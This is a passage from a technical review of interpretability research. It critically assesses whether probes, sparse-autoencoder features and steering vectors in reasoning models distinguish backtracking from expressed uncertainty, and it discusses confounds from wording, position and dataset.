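A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Reflection and backtracking were both clearly distinct from the "other" group, but only modestly distinct from each other. The abstract describes the behaviours as occupying separable regions, which is fair for the first comparison but somewhat overstates the separation in the second. The researchers themselves conclude that reflection and backtracking occupy more overlapping subspaces.

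The size of the overlap is unclear, because the researchers normalised the scores across layers. Raw scores that rose from 0.02 to 0.05 would look the same as scores that rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Separation is generally better in later layers, with a slight dip just before the last one, but the curves don't show whether it is good in any layer. Silhouette scores also compare directions with each other, so, like cosines, they don't measure how often a feature fires on the wrong kind of step.

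The labels make the result harder to interpret. The prompt for GPT-5 defines reflection as a step that checks earlier reasoning and states the model's own uncertainty, so one label combines the two main behaviours that a backtracking probe needs to be distinguished from. GPT-5 also labelled each step without seeing the steps before or after it. Any two of GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list agreed on more than 85% of steps. The keyword list assigns "Wait" and "verify" to reflection, and "Alternatively" and "another way" to backtracking.

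The researchers present this agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable, but it also shows that a short list of words reproduces most of the labels. They also don't correct the agreement for chance. If every annotator labelled 80% of steps as other, 15% as reflection and 5% as backtracking, chance would give 67% agreement, and 85% agreement would correspond to a κ of only about 0.55.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a sparse autoencoder recovers the true behaviour directions apart from their order and length. One condition is that the true directions are sufficiently different. If at most k of them are active in any step, and no two have a cosine larger than μ in size, the proof needs

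(2k − 1)μ < 1

even without noise. With ten active directions, μ has to be below about 0.05. If backtracking and uncertainty had a cosine of 0.3, the proof would only apply to steps with at most two active directions. The theorem therefore assumes much of the separation that someone studying selectivity would want to establish. The researchers checked the condition on the directions that the autoencoder had learned, because the true ones are unknown. But if it had merged two similar behaviours into a single direction, the remaining directions could still pass the check.

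### Steering with the discovered directions

The researchers also steered the model with these directions, which gives some indirect evidence of selectivity. They averaged the reflection-specific directions into one vector and removed or amplified the activation's component along that vector at the end of each step. On a set of competition problems, the number of reflection steps ranged from 58.6 to 166.9 as they varied the steering strength, compared with 90.5 without steering. Vectors learned from mathematics also changed the amount of reflection and backtracking on science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic problems (KnowLogic).

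They built another vector for confidence, without using behaviour labels. They searched for the autoencoder directions that most reduced the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours a few words. Some of these directions lay in the same regions as those for reflection and backtracking. From the published counts one can compare how much each vector reduced the two behaviours when the researchers steered to suppress them:

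| Reduction in | Behaviour's own vector | Confidence vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, science questions | 15% | 30% |
| Reflection, logic problems | 27% | 44% |
| Backtracking, science questions | 45% | 42% |
| Backtracking, logic problems | 57% | 35% |

The confidence vector suppressed reflection more than the reflection vector did in both domains, and on science questions it suppressed backtracking almost as much as the backtracking vector did. The interventions may not be equivalent in strength, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the confidence vector affected both behaviours without being fitted to either, as one would expect if reflection and backtracking shared a component related to confidence. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* draws a similar conclusion. However, the transfer results include each behaviour's own vector only for that behaviour,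 so they don't show whether suppressing backtracking also reduces reflection.

### Results on new data

A probe that is selective on mathematics problems may not be selective on legal questions, where a model's expressions of doubt might differ in wording and cause. The studies of transfer to new data mostly test probes that predict whether an answer is correct or what the model will do next. They don't measure how well a backtracking probe would transfer, though they show how much similar probes depend on their training data.

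Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven question-answering datasets and five models. They call this uncertainty estimation, but the probes were not trained to detect whether the model writes that it is unsure. The datasets fell into three groups: short factual answers, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice. They tested each probe on the dataset it was trained on, on other datasets in the same group, and on datasets from the other groups.

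Performance was clearly worse on new datasets, particularly those from another group. Linear probes on ordinary activations were among the best on the dataset they were trained on but lost much of their advantage on others. Simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the model's top few next words, transferred better. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they learn more of the patterns peculiar to one dataset.

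The way the model wrote its answers affected the probes even when the questions were the same. When Srey and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, the probes usually became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, although the answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly restored the probes' performance. The researchers suggest that short explanations add stereotyped words that carry little information about correctness. A backtracking probe may also be sensitive to a model's writing style, which would be easy to test by changing the prompt.

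In these experiments, linear probes did reasonably well with 128 to 256 labelled examples, and further examples from the same dataset brought only modest gains. Correctness may be easier to learn than backtracking, but someone who can label a few thousand sentences should probably choose them from many kinds of problem.

Other experiments found better transfer. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues introduced nine tasks based on reasoning traces, including predicting whether the model will stop reasoning soon and detecting whether it copied a hint. None of the tasks is to classify a sentence by its behaviour. They compared linear probes, sparse-autoencoder probes and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. They also tested GPT-5.2 as a monitor that reads the trace, and TF-IDF, which uses only word frequencies and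 gives less weight to words that are common across texts.

The best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks. Across the seven main tasks, TF-IDF classifiers and attention probes had the best typical results on new data. TF-IDF relies on word counts, so its strong results show why a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a text baseline. But no method was best on every task, and seven tasks are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

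The task closest to backtracking is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the test items end just before the model states an answer. The model then stops in the positive examples and continues in the negative ones, often by checking the answer again. In one trace that the researchers show, it checks an answer 13 times without changing it. A probe that can tell the two kinds of example apart is partly predicting whether the model will reconsider, but it doesn't have to distinguish a re-check from a change of approach.

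The researchers resampled 50 continuations from each candidate point and kept the point only if at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the test set by length and by problem, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising long traces or particular prompts. Every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematics traces, even when the training data contained no mathematics problems. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance in this setting, mainly because they nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop.

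With only 58 test items, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98. Still, the performance of these probes fell much less on new data than the results of Srey and colleagues would suggest. One likely reason is the variety of the training data, which combined four sources, including chemistry questions and everyday moral dilemmas. The sparse-autoencoder probe and TF-IDF did better when trained on this mixture than on mathematics. But the targets also differ, and stopping may be easier to predict across subjects than correctness.

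A similar resampling procedure would work for backtracking. Researchers could sample 50 continuations from the end of a sentence and label the point as "about to backtrack" if at least 45 of them change approach, and as a negative if at least 45 carry on. The labels would then not depend on what came next in a single trace. This would take a lot of compute and exclude the many points where the model could either change approach or carry on.

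However, the measure in this benchmark would need replacing because it has the same weakness as pooled AUROC. Ivanova and colleagues multiply the share of positives that a method detects by the share of negatives that it does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.25. The hypothetical probe that detects doubt, which fired on all 50 changes of approach and on 100 of the 950 other sentences, would score 1 × 0.89, or 0.89. If the negatives were only hedges and re-checks, it would score 0.

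Results can also vary widely between tasks even when each probe is tested on the task it was trained on. Across the 25 tasks of Mehrafarin and Konstas, each with its own probe, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone who tested only one task could have concluded that the method works very well or, with Qwen, that it hardly works. The behaviour probe of Bogdan and colleagues has been tested less widely, since all its results come from ten mathematics problems and one model.

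### Two probes that disagree about the same activations

Subhnil and Belkhiter also studied correctness and compared their probe with a strong text baseline. The baseline, a classifier based on decision trees, used eleven features of the written trace, including the frequency of verification and backtracking sentences. The probe's AUROC for predicting a correct final answer was 0.81 for both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model, while the baseline's was 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

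The differences were statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information from the activations. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the tree-based classifier, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe look better. Behaviour probes, too, should be compared with the best available text classifier, even if the probe is linear.

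This confidence probe missed more of the traces that a single step had made unrecoverable than of those that another attempt could have saved. It also tended to give the unrecoverable traces higher scores. For the larger model, it scored a random unrecoverable trace above a random recoverable one 76% of the time. After the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty and two other variables, the probe was still more likely to miss unrecoverable traces. The difference was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model but only 3.7 for the smaller one, which was below the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect.

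Another probe used activations from the same layers, but its training labels were the fraction of resampled continuations that reached a correct answer. It reversed the order, scoring the unrecoverable trace higher only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in their training schedule and in which parts of the trace they could use, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the confidence probe's mistakes clearly didn't mean that the activations lacked the information needed to rank the traces the other way.

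Similarly, if a backtracking probe trained against all other sentences also fires on doubt, a probe trained specifically against doubt might still separate backtracking from doubt in the same activations. No published study appears to have trained and tested a behaviour probe on that comparison.

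## Does the probe read the behaviour, or its wording, position and task?

A probe that separates backtracking from uncertainty on a labelled test set may still not be detecting changes of approach. These changes often come with certain words, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and they may cluster at certain points in a trace and on certain problems. A probe that relies on one of these confounds will score well wherever the confound accompanies the behaviour. Testing the probe on examples where only one of the two is present would show which it detects.

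### Comparing the probe with a text classifier

A text baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels as the probe from the words alone, and is trained and tested on the same problems. It can be as simple as a keyword list. Stronger baselines include classifiers that use word frequencies, like the TF-IDF classifiers that did well in Ivanova and colleagues' benchmark, and small language models fine-tuned on the labelled sentences.

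The baseline classifier should use the current sentence and the ones before it. Attention carries information from earlier sentences into the activation, so a classifier without them is at a disadvantage to the probe. Including later sentences would give the classifier an unfair advantage, because the annotator could use them to choose the label.

If the probe and the text baseline tie, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations reveal more than the text does. But a tie doesn't prove that the probe relies on keywords. When GPT-4o or a person labels a sentence by reading the trace, the label depends only on the text, so a good enough text classifier can match any probe.

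The comparison is more informative if both classifiers have to predict the behaviour before the sentence begins. The activation at that point may still contain a strong prediction of "Wait". Researchers can check for this by adding a baseline that uses only the probability that the model gives to "Wait" as the next token. They can also look only at points where this probability is high. If 100 such points lead to a change of approach and 200 lead to a re-check, a probe that detects only the coming "Wait" will have an AUROC close to 0.5 on them.

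### Changing the words and keeping the behaviour

A more direct test is to edit the trace, run the model on the edited version and score the sentence again. Leaving the "Wait" token out of the sentence average isn't enough, because attention has carried information about it to later tokens.

Ideally, the edits produce sets of matched sentences in which the behaviour and the marker word vary separately. The table uses the counting problem from the beginning, and its scores are invented averages over many such sets.

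| Sentence | With "Wait" | Without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "Adding them counts 12 and 24 twice, so I'll list the numbers instead." | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| "60 / 4 = 15 and 60 / 6 = 10, so both counts are right." | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Changing approach raises the probe's score by 1.2 on average, and the word "Wait" raises it by 1.3. With a threshold of 1, the probe would typically detect both changes of approach, but it would also flag the re-check that begins with "Wait". A test set in which "Wait" appeared only in changes of approach would not reveal this error.

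Edited text can also be unusual in ways that affect the activations. Researchers can allow for this by inserting or deleting a neutral word such as "So" in the same place and subtracting the effect of that edit. If they paraphrase more freely, for example by replacing "I'll list the numbers instead" with "a list is safer here", they need to check that the label still applies.

A marker can also change what the model does next, which is a harder problem. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, varied the first word of the reasoning in distilled R1 models. Openings such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to longer traces with more checking and backtracking, while "To" favoured a direct solution. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, where the models mostly reasoned directly by default, forcing the "backtracking" style improved performance by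 up to 60%. The experiment did not use probes, and its "backtracking" style included ordinary checking.

If inserting "Wait" raises a probe's score, the probe may be correctly detecting that the model has become more likely to change its approach. Sampling continuations from the edited trace would help settle this. If the score rises just as much in traces whose continuations almost never change approach, the probe is responding to the word. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that a probe could learn to recognise traces written in a backtracking style without identifying the individual backtracking steps. Comparing sentences within the same trace prevents the probe from benefiting from this.

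### Features chosen by vocabulary

Research on sparse autoencoders has faced the wording problem more openly than research on probes. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately used words to find features related to reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems, listed the words that were much more frequent in the traces, and chose ten that seemed to indicate reasoning. They then scored each of the 65,536 features in an autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model:

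ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of the average activations of all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. H ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so features that respond to only one of them score lower.

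The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. But they had selected the features for being active around words associated with these behaviours, so finding them active in passages that seem to express doubt is weak evidence that they represent doubt.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in autoencoders trained on different combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the autoencoder had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. None was present for the base Llama model on ordinary text, only 4% were present for the base model on reasoning traces, and 51% to 60% were present for the reasoning model on reasoning traces. If the features only detected words, we would expect more of them to appear when the base model processed the same words. However,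 reasoning training may have changed how the model represents "wait", and they acknowledge that their method can miss a feature whose direction has rotated.

They also steered the model with individual features. Steering with the best feature raised accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four problems. This shows that the feature can affect the model's output, but a feature that only made the model write "wait" more often might have a similar effect.

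### Trying to break a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the activity of such features could be separated from reasoning. They studied six open models in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Galichin and colleagues had trained one of the autoencoders, but Ma and colleagues selected its features by this contrast, not by ReasonScore.

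They first found the tokens on which each feature was most active, then inserted a few of them into passages of web text. They usually inserted three single tokens, but also tried short phrases and tokens with some of their usual context. They classified each feature by the largest effect any of these insertions produced. Effects are in standard deviations. The percentages pool the published counts for the three main models, which cover 14 of the 22 combinations.

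| Effect of inserting tokens | Share of candidate features |
|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

In each of the 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. For Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder, the figures were 77% on mathematics problems and 59% on general questions. A large effect from three words scattered through unrelated text is a good reason to doubt that a feature represents reasoning, although it doesn't prove that the feature responds only to those words.

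Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, then wrote counterexamples for some of the remaining features. Given the tokens and passages that activated a feature most, it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis, and paraphrased the activating passages while preserving their reasoning. Non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten attempts.

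None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Some activated on openings such as "Let's break down", and others on formal phrases such as "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This test is perhaps too severe. With ten attempts and feedback after each one, a capable model could probably find a few counterexamples to almost any classifier, including one that is right 95% of the time on natural text. Since no feature passed, the results don't show how good one would have to be to pass. The false negatives are more persuasive, because they show that a feature's activation can drop almost to zero when only the wording changes.

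### From single features to trained probes

The same tests work for a backtracking probe, but researchers should report both how easily an adversary can make it fail and how often it fails on a fixed set of counterexamples written without access to its scores. A language model could write 200 passages that change approach without the usual markers, and 200 that contain the markers but only hedge or re-check.

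The failure rates that Ma and colleagues report don't carry over to backtracking probes. Their features separated reasoning from web text, and the two differ in almost every aspect of wording, whereas a backtracking probe mostly has to separate sentences from the same traces. Their features also came from autoencoders, which tend to favour words for a separate reason.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. In it, the activation on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue of size a along one direction, such as a signal for "wait", and a random part of typical size b spread evenly over many other directions. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. If a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the random part covers 100 directions, the cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.75. A typical coefficient in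 the random part is only 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.25, so it becomes zero. By the paper's formula, at most 1.4% of the random part's squared size survives.

A trained probe can add up many weak signals because it doesn't have to represent an activation with a few features. If backtracking shifts each of 100 independent directions by 0.2 standard deviations, any one of them has an AUROC of 0.56, but their sum shifts by 2 standard deviations and has an AUROC of 0.92. A linear probe could therefore detect a behaviour that no single feature tracks. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule this out.

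However, the shifts have to be consistent. The random part of their simplified model averages zero, so it doesn't move the mean activation. If it also averages zero in other text, a linear probe can use only the cue, like the autoencoder. Logistic regression can also rely on an easy word if that word predicts its training labels.

### Comparing sentences from the same part of the trace

The position-based control tasks described earlier estimate how much a probe could gain from position. Researchers can remove that gain by comparing only sentences at similar positions.

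Suppose a test set has 100 backtracking sentences and 900 others. There are 5, 15, 35 and 45 backtracking sentences in successive quarters of their traces, while the others are spread evenly across the quarters. A probe that detects only the quarter has an AUROC of 0.68 overall and 0.50 within each quarter.

To combine the quarters into one figure, one can weight each by its number of positive–negative pairs, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, do for groups of images:

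stratified AUROC = Σ (n⁺ₛ n⁻ₛ × AUROCₛ) / Σ (n⁺ₛ n⁻ₛ)

Here n⁺ₛ and n⁻ₛ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in stratum s. A stratum without positives or without negatives contributes nothing, so very narrow strata can leave most of the data unused. The average can also hide a stratum where the probe fails. In this example, the first quarter has only 5% of the weight, so a probe that was useless for early backtracking could still have a good average.

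A stricter alternative is to use matched pairs like those suggested earlier, with the hedge or re-check taken from nearby in the same trace. This also controls for the trace's overall style, but it uses only traces that contain both behaviours.

A sentence's position can be measured as a fraction of the trace or as the number of tokens before it. The fraction depends on how much the model wrote afterwards, and backtracking itself makes a trace longer. The token count doesn't have this problem, but the 500th token may be near the end of one trace and near the start of another. Checking both measures is easy because it requires no new activations.

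### A perfect probe for three kinds of task

Holding out whole datasets, not just whole problems, tests whether a probe relies on the subject or format of the questions. This test requires every category to appear in more than one dataset. Some studies of reasoning take each category from a different source, so the dataset determines the label.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions, 250 for each of three kinds of reasoning. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0 (logic problems), the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge (science questions) and the abductive ones from αNLI, where the task is to choose the better explanation for two observations. A probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of 40, identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

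The researchers then tested what the probe had learned. A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%, necessarily, because its labels divide the questions in the same way. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four answer options. They attribute this to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject, but a real difference between deduction and induction would give the same result.

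They also report that a classifier using only the number of answer options was right 33.3% of the time, which they take as a sign that option count partly separates the categories. The figure is puzzling because only αNLI has two options, so such a classifier should correctly identify all the abductive questions and half of the others, or about 67% of all questions.

For their main result, the researchers removed the effect of format from the activations. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that format explains the separation entirely.

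### Why the result had to be chance

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset was one of the features they removed. The reason is a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a model's activations. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

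One direction of the proof uses the fact that the average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's mean activation. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. If all classes have the same mean, this lower bound is the loss from giving every example the same score, so varying the score can't reduce the loss.

Regressing activations on the dataset by least squares makes the leftover activations average zero in each dataset. Since each dataset is also a class, all three classes then have the same mean, and the theorem guarantees chance performance on the data used for the regression. (The ridge penalty leaves a small remainder.)

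Subtracting each dataset's average activation would reduce the probe to chance whatever the model represented. Suppose the model did prepare for deduction, and one entry of the activation were exactly 1 for deductive questions and 0 for all others. That entry would average 1 in LogiQA and 0 in the other two datasets, so subtracting the averages would leave 0 for every question, and the probe couldn't use it. The probe would also fall to chance if the model represented only vocabulary and format.

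The experiment therefore shows that the design can't distinguish the kind of reasoning from the dataset. This means the original 100% was no evidence for separate representations of deduction, induction and abduction, though such representations may still exist. The researchers partly acknowledge the problem, noting that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length. But deduction and induction would then probably remain separable, and vocabulary could still be the reason. A better design would take several kinds of reasoning from each dataset, or each kind from several datasets.

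The other two experiments don't fill the gap. The researchers compared each written solution with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The agreement is low, but with several hundred solutions it is about five standard errors above chance. The comparison also relies on the similarity of activations to handwritten descriptions.

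The steering experiment moved activations from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another, on up to 15 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, against an average of 31.7% with random directions of the same size. The reported p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286, which means that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With 15 questions, the average difference is little more than one correct answer. The experiment gives no evidence that the chosen direction works better than a random one, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

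The connection to backtracking probes is also looser than the title suggests. The labels describe whole questions, and the activations come from before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers also switched off Qwen's thinking mode. By contrast, a reasoning trace normally contains several behaviours, so researchers can train and test a backtracking probe on sentences from the same problems, which removes the perfect overlap between label and source.

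### When subtracting a confound is valid

Regressing out a confound can be a reasonable control if the confound and the behaviour overlap only partly. Suppose the activation contains a signal of size a for backtracking and another for the word "Wait". Subtracting the average activation of sentences with "Wait" from those sentences, and the average of the rest from the rest, removes the signal for the word. It also removes whatever part of the backtracking signal the word predicts. The remaining difference between backtracking and other sentences is

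a × (1 − φ²)

where φ is the correlation between the two labels. With φ = 0.5, 75% of the signal survives, and with φ = 0.8, 36%. At φ = 1, as with dataset and kind of reasoning, nothing does. A drop in accuracy after subtraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing φ. It is better to include both labels in the regression and subtract only the part that belongs to "Wait", which in this example would leave the whole of a. That is impossible when φ is 1, because the regression has no way to divide the signal between two identical labels.

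*LEACE* describes a case with only modest overlap, between gender and profession. The researchers removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies by equalising the class means while changing the activations as little as possible. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Most of the information about profession remained because many professions include both men and women.

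### Subtracting a rival category

Testing selectivity with the same method means removing uncertainty from the activations and checking whether the probe still detects backtracking. If each sentence has only one label, this test can make a bad probe look good.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis measured doubt. Uncertainty sentences had their mean at (2, 0), backtracking at (2, 2) and deduction at (0, 0), so doubt couldn't separate backtracking from uncertainty. Suppose deductions are four times as common as backtracking. The sentences not labelled uncertainty then average (0.4, 0.4). Subtracting that average from them, and the uncertainty average from the uncertainty sentences, moves the uncertainty mean to (0, 0) but the backtracking mean only to (1.6, 1.6). This removes doubt from the uncertainty sentences but leaves most of it in the backtracking sentences, which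 express just as much. A probe that measures only doubt now separates the two with an AUROC of 0.87, up from 0.50.

Separate labels for doubt and backtracking avoid this, but the association between them causes another problem, which He and colleagues analyse using image models. In one of their datasets, 88% of chest radiographs that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. They removed information about tubes with *LEACE*, which gives images with and without tubes the same average representation. Any linear score for a collapsed lung then has the same average in both groups, even though the condition is far more common in one of them, and this makes diagnosis less accurate. LEACE also didn't fully remove the information about tubes, which remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

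They derive how this changes AUROC if scores are normally distributed and the method only shifts them. Let β be the difference in how common backtracking is with and without doubt, and let d' be the probe's separation between backtracking and other sentences at a given level of doubt. After doubt has been removed,

AUROC = Φ((1 − β)d'/√2) for doubtful backtracking against confident non-backtracking

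AUROC = Φ((1 + β)d'/√2) for confident backtracking against doubtful non-backtracking

With β = 0.5 and d' = 2, the first falls from 0.92 to 0.76 and the second rises from 0.92 to 0.98. The second comparison matters most for selectivity, and removing doubt makes the probe look better at it than it was.

He and colleagues propose removing only the differences that remain within each diagnosis. On the radiographs, this recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance. Among images with the same diagnosis, it did not make tubes appreciably easier to detect than the original method did. A simpler way to test a probe is to remove nothing and compare backtracking with non-backtracking sentences, separately for doubtful and confident sentences.

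Both approaches require examples of all four combinations. In a larger experiment on photographs of faces, He and colleagues kept a pair of attributes only if every test fold contained at least 100 images of each combination, which excluded 15 of their 100 pairs. Many sets of labelled traces would probably fail this requirement too, because they contain so few sentences in which a model changes its approach without expressing doubt.

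## Are backtracking and uncertainty separate inside the model?

With steering, researchers can change backtracking or doubt and see whether the other changes too, without first collecting sentences that show only one of them. Published experiments suggest that the two are connected but not identical. Lowering a model's confidence makes it much more likely to reconsider an answer, while steering with directions fitted to reconsidering has far less effect on the confidence it reports. However, these experiments substitute a number from 0 to 9 for written doubt, and the probability of words such as "Wait" for a change of approach.

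### Two vectors that overlap

Venhoff and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, then rescaled it to the length of the average activation in its layer. This makes steering strengths comparable, but the vector's length no longer reflects how much the behaviour's passages differ from the rest.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token predictions. The middle layers scored highest. For both backtracking and uncertainty, they chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score measures any change in the predictions, so a high score doesn't mean that the vector makes backtracking in particular more likely.

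Venhoff and colleagues explain the moderate positive cosine between the backtracking and uncertainty vectors by suggesting that models often express doubt before they change their approach. This order alone could produce some overlap because of how they built the vectors. The average for a backtracking passage includes the token just before it, which may come from a sentence expressing doubt. The rarity of both categories would also raise the cosine, as the earlier baseline calculation showed.

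The paper's evidence that backtracking and uncertainty are different mechanisms comes from steering. It added and subtracted each vector while the models worked on 50 new tasks, and measured the share of tokens that showed the corresponding behaviour. Adding either vector increased its behaviour, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But the paper doesn't describe how the backtracking vector affected uncertainty, or how the uncertainty vector affected backtracking. Without those two results the conclusion doesn't follow, because a single vector that controlled both behaviours could have produced the same measurements.

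### Steering with each vector and measuring every behaviour

One test that could support the claim is to steer with each vector in turn and measure the change in every behaviour. The table shows three invented outcomes. Each cell gives the changes in the number of backtracking and uncertainty sentences per trace, in that order.

| Vector added | Separate mechanisms | One shared mechanism | Doubt leads to backtracking |
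|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | +6, 0 | +6, +6 | +6, +1 |
| Uncertainty | 0, +6 | +6, +6 | +5, +6 |

The results Venhoff and colleagues describe correspond to the first number in the top row and the second number in the bottom row. Both are +6 in all three columns, so only the other two numbers can distinguish the possibilities.

A simple approximation helps to interpret such a table. If the steering is weak, the change in behaviour j from adding α times the vector v is roughly

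change in j ≈ α g_j·v

Here g_j is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation. It measures how much a small change in each entry of the activation changes the behaviour through the later layers. The effect therefore depends on both v and how those layers process it. Two dissimilar vectors can increase the same behaviour if both have a positive dot product with g_j.

Counts of tokens or sentences are a better measure for this test than shares, because more of one behaviour automatically means a smaller share for the others. If a trace has 10 backtracking sentences, 10 uncertainty sentences and 80 others, adding 10 backtracking sentences lowers the share of uncertainty from 10% to 9.1%, even though the number of uncertainty sentences is unchanged. The strengths of the vectors also need to be matched, for example so that each vector changes the behaviour it targets by the same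 proportion.

One behaviour can also lead to another through the text the model writes. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a model's final-answer sentence with a hedge, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or a similar word rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three of their models. In Qwen 3 32B, a neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points. An uncertainty vector that made a model write more hedges would therefore probably increase backtracking too, even if the model represented the two separately. Researchers can exclude this route by steering at a single token and measuring what the model is about to do before it has written anything under the vector's influence.

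### A direction from a model that doesn't backtrack

Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reasoning model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences. Ward and colleagues then ran both models over these traces and computed a difference-of-means vector for each, using layer 10 activations at the tokens shortly before a backtracking sentence.

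The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect in the ordinary model. In the approximation above, the vectors are similar in both models but g differs. Reasoning training evidently made the later layers respond to something that the ordinary model already represented but did not use for backtracking.

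Ward and colleagues suggest only that the direction represents some more abstract concept. That concept could be uncertainty. Tracking whether a passage is going wrong would help a model predict text, and reasoning training could then have taught the model to act on this information. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ward, Lin and colleagues say that they investigated whether the direction represents "uncertainty" and that the results were inconclusive.

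The published comparisons don't settle this. Ward and colleagues compared their vector with five other ways of changing the activations:

- adding the average activation
- adding random noise
- making each activation longer
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for restating the problem

The backtracking vector increased the share of "Wait" by far more than any of the controls. This shows that an arbitrary disturbance would not work as well, and that the vector differs from those for two behaviours that are easy to distinguish from backtracking. A vector for uncertainty would have been a much harder comparison, and the researchers already had the labels to build one.

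Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, and its output seemed to remain coherent. One possible reason is that the model reacts to disturbed activations as it would to a mistake in its reasoning. A table of steering effects should therefore include random vectors of the same length. If these raised backtracking by one sentence per trace, the same increase from the uncertainty vector would not be evidence that uncertainty and backtracking are linked.

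The experiment also relied on counting words such as "Hmm", which can express doubt without any change of approach, so it may not separate the two behaviours in the output. According to GPT-4o, 63% of the sentences that the keyword rule selected without steering were backtracking, and this fell to 48% at the strongest steering. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the rule's selections correct. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o had labelled backtracking sentences as uncertainty. A natural follow-up would be to steer the ordinary model, where the vector doesn't cause backtracking, and count expressions of doubt. An increase would be good evidence that the vector represents something like uncertainty.

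### Steering confidence at an answer

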